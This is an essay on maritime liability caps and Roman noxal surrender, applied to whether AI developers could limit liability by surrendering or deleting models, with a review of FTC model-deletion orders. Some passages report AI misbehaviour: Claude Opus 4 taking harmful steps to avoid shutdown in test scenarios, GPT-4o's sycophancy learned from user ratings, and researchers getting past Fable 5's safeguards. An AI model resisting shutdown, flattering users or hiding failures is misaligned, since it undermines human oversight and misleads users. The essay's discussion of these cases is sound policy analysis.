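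The transfer to a trustee is the part of the Act closest to noxal surrender. In *Norwich v. Wright* (1871), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an owner could discharge its liability by such a transfer even if the collision had reduced the ship's value. The owner of *La Bourgogne*, a French liner that sank after a collision in 1898, made this kind of transfer. The Supreme Court recounted in 1908 that the trial court had accepted it although only lifeboats and life rafts remained.

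Roman law gave the whole slave to the first victim to win a judgment. The American court instead divides the fund in proportion to each claimant's losses, so nobody gains by winning first. But a few very large property claims can leave little for people who were hurt. In the 1930s, Congress therefore required the owners of most seagoing ships to add money for death and injury claims if the share of the fund available for them falls below a fixed amount per ton, now $420. Only the injured and the families of the dead can draw on the added money.

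Suppose a 95,000-ton ship leaves a fund of $43.7 million to cover $100 million in death and injury claims and $1.9 billion in property claims. Without the supplement, death and injury claimants would share $2.2 million, about two cents per dollar claimed. The supplement raises their share to $39.9 million, or 40 cents per dollar, while property owners still get two cents. Tugs, barges, tankers and fishing vessels are exempt from the supplement, so people hurt by those ships must rely on the ordinary fund. Congress last raised the supplement's dollar figure in 1984, and inflation has since removed about two thirds of its value.

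### The value of a wreck

Courts value the ship at the end of the voyage on which the accident happened. In *Thommasen and Another v. Whitwill and Others* (1882), the Circuit Court for the Eastern District of New York applied this rule to a ship that had sunk after hitting another. More damage to the ship therefore leaves a smaller fund for paying claims, although a worse wreck will often have hurt more people.

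The most famous example is the *Titanic*, which sank in April 1912. Its British owner petitioned the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York to limit its liability. The court's *Final Decree* (1916) records what the company said was left: fourteen lifeboats worth about $4,520, $2,073.13 in cargo charges and $85,212.41 in passenger fares. The total was $91,805.54, more than nine tenths of it from fares. By April 1913 the court had received 651 claims for a total of $16,604,731.63, so the fund would have paid just over half a cent per dollar claimed. If the *Titanic* had reached New York badly damaged, the owner would have had to add the value of the hull to the fund.

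The Supreme Court ruled in 1914 that a foreign owner could use the Act, but no court decided whether this owner qualified for the cap. According to Patel, the claimants settled before the final trial for $664,000. That was about seven times the proposed fund but only 4% of the amount claimed.

An owner who loses a ship can still collect insurance on it. In 1886 the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the owner could keep this money rather than add it to the fund for claimants. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea of surrender, because an owner with full insurance can hand over a few lifeboats, receive the value of the lost ship from an insurer and leave the claimants with almost nothing.

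### When the owner loses the cap

An owner cannot limit its liability if it had "privity or knowledge" of the fault that caused the accident. The Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (2024) describes a two-step test. The claimants must first prove that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident, and the owner owes nothing if they fail. If they succeed, the owner must prove that it was not privy to the fault.

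The law treats a company as knowing what its senior people know, including a manager or superintendent who supervises the relevant part of the business. In death and injury cases, it also treats the owner as knowing whatever the ship's master knew when the voyage began. The owner must choose a competent crew and fix any defects that reasonable diligence would uncover. On this point the Act is stricter than the Roman knowledge rule, because an owner gains nothing by failing to look for defects.

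Two collisions with fixed structures show when shipowners can and cannot limit their liability. A fishing vessel owned by Omega Protein hit an oil platform after its captain failed to keep a proper lookout or make good use of the radar. Patel adds that a faulty refrigeration system had distracted the crew. The company had not made sure that the captain knew everything the radar could do, and it had no rule on when to use the anti-collision alarm. The courts still let it limit its liability, because the captain had a spotless record and had made a navigational error. The owner of the cargo ship that destroyed part of Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge and killed 35 people was not allowed to limit its liability. Some of the crew held invalid licences, and the owner had an unwritten policy of telling crews to disobey certain maritime regulations.

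AI developers would often fail this test. Their senior staff usually decide which safety tests to run and whether a model is ready for release, so a negligent decision about either would be the company's own. OpenAI appears to have made such a decision when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. A cap on these terms would mostly help a developer with sound procedures and a competent team when a junior employee made an isolated mistake.

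### The *Dali* and the Key Bridge

Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power as it left Baltimore, regained it, lost it again and hit a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed and killed six construction workers. Wreckage blocked the port's main channel until June.

Within a week, the ship's Singaporean owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked the federal court in Maryland to clear them of liability or cap it at about $43.7 million. They valued the ship at $90 million, according to Rep. Garamendi's office, but expenses reduced that figure by about half. The state eventually settled for more than fifty times the proposed cap.

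| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Owner and manager propose a cap | $43.7 million |
| August 2024 | An insurer pays Maryland under its policy on the bridge | $350 million |
| October 2024 | Owner and manager settle with the US government | $101.98 million |
| May 2026 | Owner and manager settle with Maryland | $2.25 billion |
| May 2026 | Owner and manager settle with the six workers' families | Confidential |

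The federal government recovered almost all of the $103.08 million it claimed for clearing the channel and responding to the collapse, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit*. That settlement alone was more than twice the proposed cap, but it is weak evidence about the Act because the government relied partly on pollution and waterway statutes with their own liability rules.

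Maryland sought the cost of the bridge, lost tolls and compensation for environmental damage. It did not dispute that Grace Ocean could invoke the Act, but argued that Synergy could not, because a manager is not an owner. Insurance Journal reports that in January 2026 Judge James Bredar refused to rule before trial that Synergy could not invoke the Act. A sixteen-day trial was to begin on 1 June. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, it would have covered only the questions under the Act: whether negligence or an unseaworthy ship had caused the collapse, and whether the companies were privy to the fault.

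The evidence on privity was mixed. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the blackout to one loose signal wire and blamed the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, which supported the owner's argument that the defect was hidden. Patel describes an account less favourable to the owner, in which vibration had been loosening parts for some time and the ship had lost power several times in the days before the crash. Maryland argued that proper management would have corrected the problem before the *Dali* left its berth.

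The state never had to prove it, because the companies settled. *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026), from the Maryland Attorney General's Office, made the $2.25 billion settlement public on 12 May. By the end of the month the companies had also settled with the workers' families and with a man who survived the fall into the river. Riviera, a shipping publication, counted more than 30 settlements and reported that Bredar then postponed the trial. None of the settlements contains an admission of wrongdoing.

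Two rulings followed in August, but neither concerned the cap. On 3 August a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the owner and manager's lawsuit against Hyundai. The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere* explains that the court thought another forum was more suitable and did not consider whether the ship was defective. The owner and manager have appealed, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*.

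On 25 August Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims for lost business. He applied the Supreme Court's 1927 decision in *Robins Dry Dock*, which generally bars people from recovering purely economic losses unless the accident damaged their own property. Dockworkers who lost shifts and companies that could not ship their goods therefore got nothing, as would have happened even if the owner had lost the cap. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, lists the surviving claims as Baltimore's for a damaged water main, the county's for its waterways and shoreline, and four for cargo. By then, the parties had settled or dropped all but 10 of the original 54 claims, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*.

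So no court has decided whether the *Dali*'s owner or manager could limit its liability, but a criminal case may produce relevant evidence. In May 2026 the Justice Department charged two Synergy companies and the ship's technical superintendent with 18 counts, including misconduct or neglect resulting in death. A superintendent's knowledge of a fault can defeat the cap. WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* gives the trial date as October 2027.

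The Act may have reduced what Maryland received. The law firm Browne Jacobson calls it "a powerful negotiating lever", since the companies could hope to owe about $44 million against claims of more than $5 billion. The $2.25 billion settlement is consistent with this. If the state had been certain to win $5 billion without the cap, $2.25 billion would have been a reasonable settlement for a defendant with a 55 per cent chance of keeping the cap. But Maryland says it examined the companies' resources and insurance limits and took the most it could get, so the discount may reflect how much money was available more than anyone's view of the Act.

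### Limits based on tonnage

Many other maritime countries calculate the limit from the size of the ship, so a sinking does not lower it. British law already worked this way when the *Titanic* sank. Its limit of £15 a ton for accidents that killed people came to about £700,000, compared with roughly £19,000 under the American Act.

The main international agreement is the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims of 1976. A 1996 protocol raised its limits, and they rose again in 2015. The United States has not joined the convention or the protocol. The convention sets its limits in special drawing rights, a unit of the International Monetary Fund that was worth about $1.33 when the Key Bridge fell. For property claims, the limit under the protocol is 1.51 million units for a ship of up to 2,000 tons. Each further ton adds 604 units up to 30,000 tons, 453 units from there to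 70,000 tons, and 302 units above that. A separate fund, twice as large, covers death and injury claims.

For a ship of the *Dali*'s size, about 95,000 tons, this gives 44.1 million units for property and 88.2 million for death and injury.

| | US Act of 1851 | 1976 convention with the 1996 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a ship like the *Dali* | $43.7 million, plus up to about $40 million for death and injury | About $58 million for property and $117 million for death and injury |
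| If the ship sinks | The fund loses the value of the ship, but the supplement remains | The limit stays the same |
| What removes the limit | Fault that senior managers knew of or should have discovered | The owner's own intentional or reckless act |
| Who has to prove it | The owner must disprove privity | The claimant must prove intent or recklessness |

The convention raised the limits but made them harder for claimants to exceed. They must show that the owner personally meant to cause the loss or acted "recklessly, and with knowledge that such loss would probably result". Ordinary carelessness by a senior manager is not enough. Maryland was probably better off under the older American law, despite its smaller fund. The convention's two funds together would have held about $175 million, less than a tenth of the state's settlement, and a loose wire is poor evidence of the recklessness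 the state would have had to prove to recover more.

### Should the cap survive?

The case for limitation in 1851 was that an owner could lose a fortune through the mistakes of a crew on the other side of an ocean. Few people would invest in ships at that risk, and an owner could do little to supervise a captain once the ship had sailed. Radio and satellites have since weakened the point about supervision. Several American courts have criticised the 1851 Act as out of date. The Congressional Research Service quotes one that called it a creative device from a time before most businesses were limited companies or could buy today's insurance. Investors in a modern shipping company can normally lose only the money they invested, with or without the Act. The same is true of investors in AI developers, so the old argument about attracting investment gives little support to limiting developers'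 liability.

Defenders of the limit now stress insurance and competition. One commentator cited by the Congressional Research Service argues that insurers set premiums assuming that owners can limit their liability, so repeal would make cover much more expensive. Defenders also argue that American owners would be at a disadvantage without a cap, since most shipping nations have one. The *Dali* settlement shows that an owner can pay far more than the value of one ship, but not what premiums would be if such payments became routine.

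Victims can object to the cap, as they could to noxal surrender, that they are as innocent as the owner. They also usually have less insurance than a shipping company. Valuing the ship after the accident is especially hard to defend, because it ties victims' compensation to how well the ship survived. It also makes the cap a poor measure of how much care the owner should have taken.

Congress has come close to repealing the Act only once, in 2010, when the House of Representatives passed a bill to remove its main limits but the Senate did not act on it. In 2022, after a fire on the dive boat *Conception* killed 34 people, Congress excluded many small passenger vessels from the limits. Since the Key Bridge collapse, most proposals have sought to raise the cap rather than remove it. The Maritime Executive's *New Bill Would Make Shipowner Pay More for Destruction of Key Bridge* describes a 2024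 proposal to raise the limit for foreign-flagged ships to ten times the value of the ship and its cargo, minus expenses. Under that proposal, the limit for the *Dali* would have been several hundred million dollars, well below what Maryland obtained. Louisiana Law Review's *The Bridge is Falling* also argues for a larger fund, paid for by owners and their insurers.

In *Reforming the Limitation Act*, Adams (2026) opposes repeal because the United States depends on foreign ships for its trade. She would instead require foreign-flagged vessels to carry insurance based on their size and maintenance. This would fix the worst feature of the 1851 rule, because the money would be available whatever happened to the ship. Owners would pay for cover before the voyage and could no longer settle claims by surrendering the wreck.

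### Ships that steer themselves

Autonomous ships would make the privity test harder to apply. Courts have generally let an owner limit liability when a competent crew made a navigation mistake, but not when the owner ignored a defect that reasonable diligence would have revealed. A court could treat a navigation program as either captain or equipment. If it treated the program as a captain, an owner who had chosen a well-tested system could keep the cap after the program made a single bad decision. If it treated the program as equipment, the owner would have to show that reasonable checks would not have found the flaw. An owner who ran the ship from an office on shore would also find it harder to claim that senior managers were too far away to know about the problem.

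The company that wrote the program would probably have no cap on its liability. The Act protects shipowners and charterers who crew, supply and navigate a ship themselves, but it does not mention shipbuilders. So Maryland settled with the *Dali*'s owner and manager but still intends to pursue Hyundai, which built the ship, for its share of the damage. An AI developer that makes and runs its own model resembles both the owner and the builder, and shipping law offers a cap only for the owner's role.

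## What a developer could surrender

A developer could give a model's weights to a victim or a court and keep running an identical copy, which the owner of a slave, a horse or a ship could not do. Surrender would be meaningful only if the developer also destroyed its remaining copies and someone could verify this. That is difficult for a hosted model and impossible once the weights are public.

### What recent withdrawals left in place

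In the best-documented withdrawals, the developer ended access to a model without announcing that it had deleted anything. OpenAI has taken some form of GPT-4o away from ChatGPT users three times. The first was the April 2025 rollback of the sycophantic update. The second came on 7 August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that users had no transition period and that ChatGPT switched their old conversations to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. The next day, after an outcry, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August every paying user had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

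OpenAI ended up giving fifteen days' notice. It announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* confirm that the retirement took place on 13 February. OpenAI said it had already used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The API followed a slower timetable. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* gives 16 February as the end date for one chat version, while others stayed available. The earliest version, dated 13 May 2024, was not due to stop until 23 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Other versions remained even then. OpenAI's developer documentation defines "shutdown" as the point at which a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, a definition that does not mention the weights.

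Anthropic's withdrawal of June 2026 was faster and more complete. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US Commerce Department sent it a letter. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

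Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. The fix Anthropic described was a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, so the company did not have to give up the underlying model. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

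| Withdrawal | What users lost | What stayed available | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The newest version | The previous version | OpenAI worked on fixes |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Access in ChatGPT | Access through the API | Paying users had it back within five days |
| Claude Opus 3, January 2026 | Open access through the API | Access for paying Claude.ai users, and through the API on request | Anthropic gave the retired model a newsletter |
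| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Access in ChatGPT | Most API versions | OpenAI retired API versions in stages |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All access | Anthropic's other models | Access returned after 19 days |

The developers could reverse nearly all of these steps without training anything again.

### Which model would count?

A Roman victim could usually identify the slave who had stolen the goods, but harm from a model may come from the base model, later training, or the filters and instructions around it. A developer would prefer to surrender the smallest part.

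The April 2025 update shows how small that part could be. OpenAI tentatively blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to raise. Users sometimes reward agreeable answers, so the signal probably encouraged flattery. If a court had let OpenAI settle its liability by deleting the update, OpenAI would have lost a file it had already taken out of service. It would have kept the base model, the previous version and the ratings, and could have built much the same thing again.

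A wider definition would include products that had harmed nobody. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive security work. If Fable 5's safeguards failed and it injured someone, surrendering the underlying model would also take Mythos 5 away from those partners. Surrendering only "Fable 5" would let Anthropic keep the same weights under another name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro also share an underlying model.

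OpenAI trains new models partly on ideal responses, some of which existing models have written, so a model's habits could also pass to a successor that shares none of its weights. Noxal surrender applied only to the offender, so an owner who gave up a thief kept any other slaves the thief had taught to steal. But a developer that still has the training data, the code and a half-trained version of the model may be able to produce another copy easily, which a Roman owner could not do with a slave.

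A court could avoid arguing about names by requiring the developer to give up every version it holds that behaves in the harmful way under an agreed test. This seems the most workable definition, but it needs such a test. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy in April 2025, and flattery is a matter of degree, so the two sides would argue about where to draw the line.

### Who would take it?

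A Roman owner could surrender a slave to only one of several victims, but a developer could give a complete copy of a model's weights to each person its chatbot had injured. Few victims could do much with a copy, since a leading model needs expensive computers to run, and a bereaved family is unlikely to want the chatbot it blames for a death. Victims would therefore want to sell their copies. A buyer would pay only to use the model or to learn how to build one like it, so compensating victims this way could put the harmful model back into service with a new operator and perhaps weaker filters.

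A surrendered model can raise money for victims only if someone else can use it, but any such use would leave the public unprotected. Shipping law faces this conflict to a lesser degree, because a trustee can sell a damaged ship for the claimants' benefit, and once repaired, the ship is no more dangerous than others.

Handing the model to the state would follow the precedent of the deodand. It would also give the government a working copy of a model it may want for its own reasons, particularly one as good at finding security flaws as Mythos 5. Some transfers might be unlawful. While the June 2026 order was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to hand either model to a victim who was a foreign national.

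A custodian could instead keep the weights sealed and open them only to courts and approved researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests something similar for a different purpose in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He would like Anthropic to arrange for others to preserve its old models if the company fails, because its own promise to preserve them would then lapse. Custody is probably the best way to take a dangerous model from its developer without destroying it. The victims would still receive nothing, because a custodian who may not sell or license the model has no income from it to share.

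Some GPT-4o users want OpenAI to release the model publicly. On 7 October 2026 a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed that the company publish the weights of models it no longer develops. According to 量子位, the proposal does not cover training data, methods or internal tools. OpenAI would permanently lose exclusive control of any model it published, a greater loss than any of its withdrawals has caused. But GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the lawsuits, would also spread, and no one could then correct it.

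### What is it worth?

BlueBeba also accuses OpenAI of treating GPT-4o as obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to lock away forever. Both can be true, because a model may earn its developer very little and still be worth a great deal to a competitor, who could run it, study it or train other models on its answers.

Suppose a developer spent $300 million training a model. The model will bring in $5 million more than it costs to run before a successor replaces it, and a rival would pay $100 million for the weights. A court could defend using any of these three figures as the model's value. The first is what the developer spent, the second is what it would lose by ending access, and the third is what a sale would raise for victims. If the developer owed $50 million, capping its liability at the model's value would reduce that to $5 million if the court used the lost income, but would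 change nothing if it used either of the other figures.

Courts can value a ship by what similar ships sell for, but leading developers seldom sell the weights of their closed models, so a court valuing a model would have to rely on experts hired by each side. Usage figures would not establish a model's value either. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But the company had brought the model back only for paying users, so the share among people who could choose it was presumably higher. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people.

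The value of a surrendered model also depends on when it is measured. GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users until August 2025, and six months later OpenAI considered it dispensable. A developer that could choose when to surrender would wait until a successor had taken over and the old model was nearly worthless. A court could remove this incentive by valuing the model on the day of the injury. That would also avoid the worst feature of the American shipping rule, which values the ship after the accident, so the fund for claimants shrinks as the damage to the ship grows.

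### Proving that no copy remains

Deleting a model is harder to verify than transferring a ship, which an inspector can confirm by looking. To verify a deletion, the inspector would have to search the computers that trained and served the model, the backups, and any machines belonging to partners. Fable 5, for instance, reached customers through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. The developer itself may have no power to search its partners' machines. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete models built on certain data but only to ask third parties to do the same.

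The usual way to find copies of a file is to compare hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single number changes the hash, so someone who stored the weights at slightly lower precision, or trained the model for a few more minutes, would have a model that behaved almost identically but whose hash matched none on the inspector's list. A hidden copy also gives no sign of its existence until somebody runs it. An inspector could therefore confirm that the known copies had been deleted, but not that no others existed.

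A court could adapt the Roman penalty for owners who falsely denied having the slave responsible for the harm. It would ask the developer's senior staff to swear that they had deleted every copy of the model, and would restore the developer's full liability if a copy turned up.

Whether deletion would work as a form of surrender depends on the chance of catching a developer that secretly keeps a copy. Suppose the developer owes $10 million and the model is worth $3 million to it. If it deletes the model, it loses $3 million. If it lies and keeps a copy, it loses nothing unless it is caught, and then it pays the $10 million. Lying therefore costs less on average unless the chance of being caught is above 30%, which is the model's value divided by the debt. With a debt of $4 million, the threshold is 75%. Making a developer that is caught pay double the debt would halve both percentages.

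These calculations treat the company as one person weighing gains and losses, which probably makes concealment look easier than it is. To keep and use a secret copy, the company would need several engineers to stay silent, and any of them could report it. A copy that nobody dared to use would also be worth much less than $3 million. Sworn statements, penalties and whistleblower protection might therefore be enough for a hosted model, although they would not guard against a copy stolen without the developer's knowledge.

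### What would disappear with the model

Deletion can destroy evidence victims need. A plaintiff who alleges a design defect may want an expert to run the version that caused the harm, repeat the conversation many times, and compare it with a safer alternative. That requires the weights, along with the system prompt, filters and settings used at the time. If the developer deleted the model to settle with one family, the next family to sue would lose its best chance of showing how the model behaved. American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, so a developer that rushed to delete a harmful model might worsen its legal position.

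Records of conversations matter too, and litigants already fight over them. In July 2026 *The New York Times* and other news organisations asked a federal judge to sanction OpenAI in their copyright case. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Saved weights would not make up for missing logs, because a model has no record of what it told a particular user. Anthropic required Fable 5 customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. But someone who sued six months after an injury might need records that the company had no reason to keep that long.

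Researchers would also lose material for comparing old models with new ones, which is one of four reasons Anthropic gave in November 2025 for preserving its models. The second is that some users value a particular model even when a more capable one is available. The third is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and when the testers left it no acceptable way to object, it sometimes took harmful steps to avoid shutdown. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if the company keeps their weights. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

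The promise covers models that Anthropic has released to the public and those it uses heavily inside the company. If a surrender rule required deletion, a developer in Anthropic's position could benefit from the rule only by breaking its promise. The safety argument is harder to assess. If models do behave worse when they expect to be replaced, a law that made deletion the normal result of causing harm could give them a reason to hide their failures. But the evidence comes from invented scenarios, and developers can train models to respond differently. The research argument is stronger, and custody would satisfy it just as well as preservation by the developer.

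Withdrawing a model harms people who depend on it, even when the developer keeps the weights. One user whom Willison quoted in August 2025 relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay", and found that GPT-5 affected their ability to work. Developers can reduce this loss, but not remove it, by providing a replacement. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it automatically moved customised chatbots built on that model to the closest newer ones. Lee points out that many separate organisations may rely on the same model, so destroying it can burden innocent companies while barely affecting the one at fault. A large developer with a successor ready may lose little by giving up an old model that a small customer has built a business around.

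### Weights that are already public

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so that other organisations could run and customise them on their own equipment. If one of the models injured people, OpenAI could not recall the copies already downloaded, because they work without any connection to the company.

The Roman jurist Ulpian held that if a bear escaped and hurt somebody, its former owner was not liable under the ordinary animal rule, because the bear had stopped being the owner's property when it escaped. That argument is a poor fit for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because the developer releases them deliberately. The Roman edict against keeping bears beside a public road is a closer match, since it penalised people for exposing the public to the animal.

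In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone compare abandoned AI-controlled robots with the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released into the Florida Everglades. Florida now pays hunters to kill the snakes. They observe that a lawsuit can help victims of such a robot if the robot has a traceable and solvent owner, hardware that can be sold, or insurance coverage. Published weights usually have a traceable developer, but they have no resale value because anyone can download them free. Hunting down copies of the weights would also be less effective than hunting pythons, because anyone with a remaining copy can replace the ones that others delete.

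If liability were capped at the value of the surrendered model, a developer that had published the model's weights would owe almost nothing, even though it could do little to withdraw the model. This is a strong reason not to apply such a cap to models with published weights.

The developer of an open-weight model could still give up money. A law could require it to hand over what it had earned from the model, or to buy insurance before publishing the weights. The law could also set a fixed limit on liability that did not depend on the model's value after the accident. Many maritime countries base such a limit on a ship's tonnage. The computing power used in training might replace tonnage, since it roughly indicates a model's size and does not change after release. But the developer would then pay a limited sum in damages, and the harmful model would remain in use.

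## Orders to delete models

US regulators already order companies to delete models, but they do not cancel anything the companies owe in return. By Lee's count, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had used this remedy against at least ten companies by early 2025. Each had to destroy any models it had built with certain data, usually because it had collected the data unlawfully. Lawyers call this model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement normally means handing over the profit from a wrong, but deleting a model does not involve paying anyone.

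### What an order requires

The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected data on more than 50 million Facebook users through an app. The company told the app's users that it would not collect identifying information, but it did, and it reportedly used the data to build profiles of voters. It declared bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the charges, according to the FTC (2019). The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required it to destroy the Facebook data and any work product made from it, "including any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part," from that data. Once the order took effect, the company had ten days to do this and thirty days to confirm it under oath. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data, stop benefiting from the data, and open its records to the agency, but it did not have to make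 a payment.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, which could group pictures by the faces in them. The company switched this feature on for everyone, and for a time only people in three US states and the European Union could turn it off, according to the FTC. It used some customers' photos to develop its own face recognition software, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which the agency made final in May 2021, gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric data of Ever's users. The company also had to get people's express consent before using their photos to train face recognition in the future.

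Everalbum could keep a model that it had a legal duty to preserve as evidence, provided it told the FTC and deleted the model once the duty ended. A similar exception would keep a deletion order from destroying evidence that injured chatbot users need for their own lawsuits.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed innocent customers, searched them or called the police. The FTC accused the company of failing to test the system's accuracy or train its staff properly. Under a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid had to delete the photos it had collected and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". It also accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. If it later used other biometric systems, it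 would have to investigate customers' complaints and tell customers when it enrolled them in a database.

The Rite Aid order is the closest the FTC has come to ordering a model deleted for harmful behaviour. It was the first deletion order in which the FTC objected to how a company had used an AI system rather than how it had obtained data. But Rite Aid had acquired the system from two outside vendors, and the order covered only models made from Rite Aid's photos. As Lee points out, these may not have included the model that misidentified customers.

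### Has deletion ever replaced compensation?

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, lists FTC orders up to January 2025. Several of them combined deletion with a payment.

| Company and year of final order | What the FTC alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It deceived Facebook users about collecting their data | None |
| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users about face recognition and deleted accounts | None |
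| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, 2022 | It collected children's data without parental consent | Civil penalty |
| Ring, 2023 | It let staff and contractors watch videos from customers' homes | Monetary judgment |
| Edmodo, 2023 | It collected children's data without parental consent | Civil penalty |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | It used face recognition without reasonable safeguards | None in the FTC's announcement |
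| Avast, 2024 | It sold browsing data after promising to block tracking | $16.5 million |

WW, Ring, Edmodo and Avast had to pay money as well as delete models. A civil penalty goes to the government, so paying one does not necessarily compensate the people the company wronged.

The companies that paid nothing may have avoided payment for reasons other than deleting their models. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt. Everalbum owed no damages or penalties unless it later broke the order, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*. The FTC generally had no power to impose civil penalties for a first privacy offence, and it urged Congress to change this in a letter about the Everalbum case. Rite Aid was also going through bankruptcy, though the FTC did not give that as a reason for requiring no payment. Neither the Cambridge Analytica order nor the Everalbum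 order provides that deletion settles users' claims.

Most of these orders were negotiated, so a company could have offered to delete a model in exchange for a smaller payment without either side recording the bargain. Such a bargain would still have reduced only the company's debt to the agency, leaving its liability to injured people unchanged.

Deletion may also have become a substitute for monetary remedies the FTC lost. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* that the FTC's main power to seek injunctions does not let it make companies give up past profits. Margot Kaminski, reviewing recent scholarship for Jotwell, suggests that two commissioners who championed deletion may have been building a substitute for the enforcement tools the agency was losing. This could help explain why deletion became more common, but not why it began, since the FTC had ordered it against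 Cambridge Analytica and negotiated it with Everalbum before the ruling. Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling does not affect deletion orders, because they control future use of a model and involve no payment.

The FTC has not always sought deletion where it might have. When it accused Amazon in 2023 of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings, it let the company keep the models it had already trained. Amazon only had to stop using recordings for training once the law required it to delete them. In January 2025 the agency still included model deletion in new orders against the data companies Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla.

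In March 2026, however, the FTC settled with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas without requiring deletion or payment. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with location data, and that OkCupid and Match had tried to conceal this sharing. The settlement only prohibits them from misrepresenting how they handle personal data.

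OkCupid's photos went to Clarifai, which makes face recognition software. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and says it also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. One settlement is weak evidence of a change in policy, but the FTC could have required OkCupid to tell Clarifai to delete the models, as it had required Rite Aid to tell companies that received its photos.

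### How much bad data should condemn a model?

Wilf-Townsend objects mainly to the phrase "in whole or in part", which he says creates a "no bad bytes" rule. Under that rule, a company must destroy a model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. He accepts that the result was plausibly fair in the early cases, because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built specialised tools largely from data they should not have had.

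Large language models are different because they learn from so much text. Developers measure that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, so Shakespeare would account for about 0.000009% of the total. If training on his works had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would require OpenAI to delete the whole model, although they contribute almost nothing to its ability to write software or translate documents.

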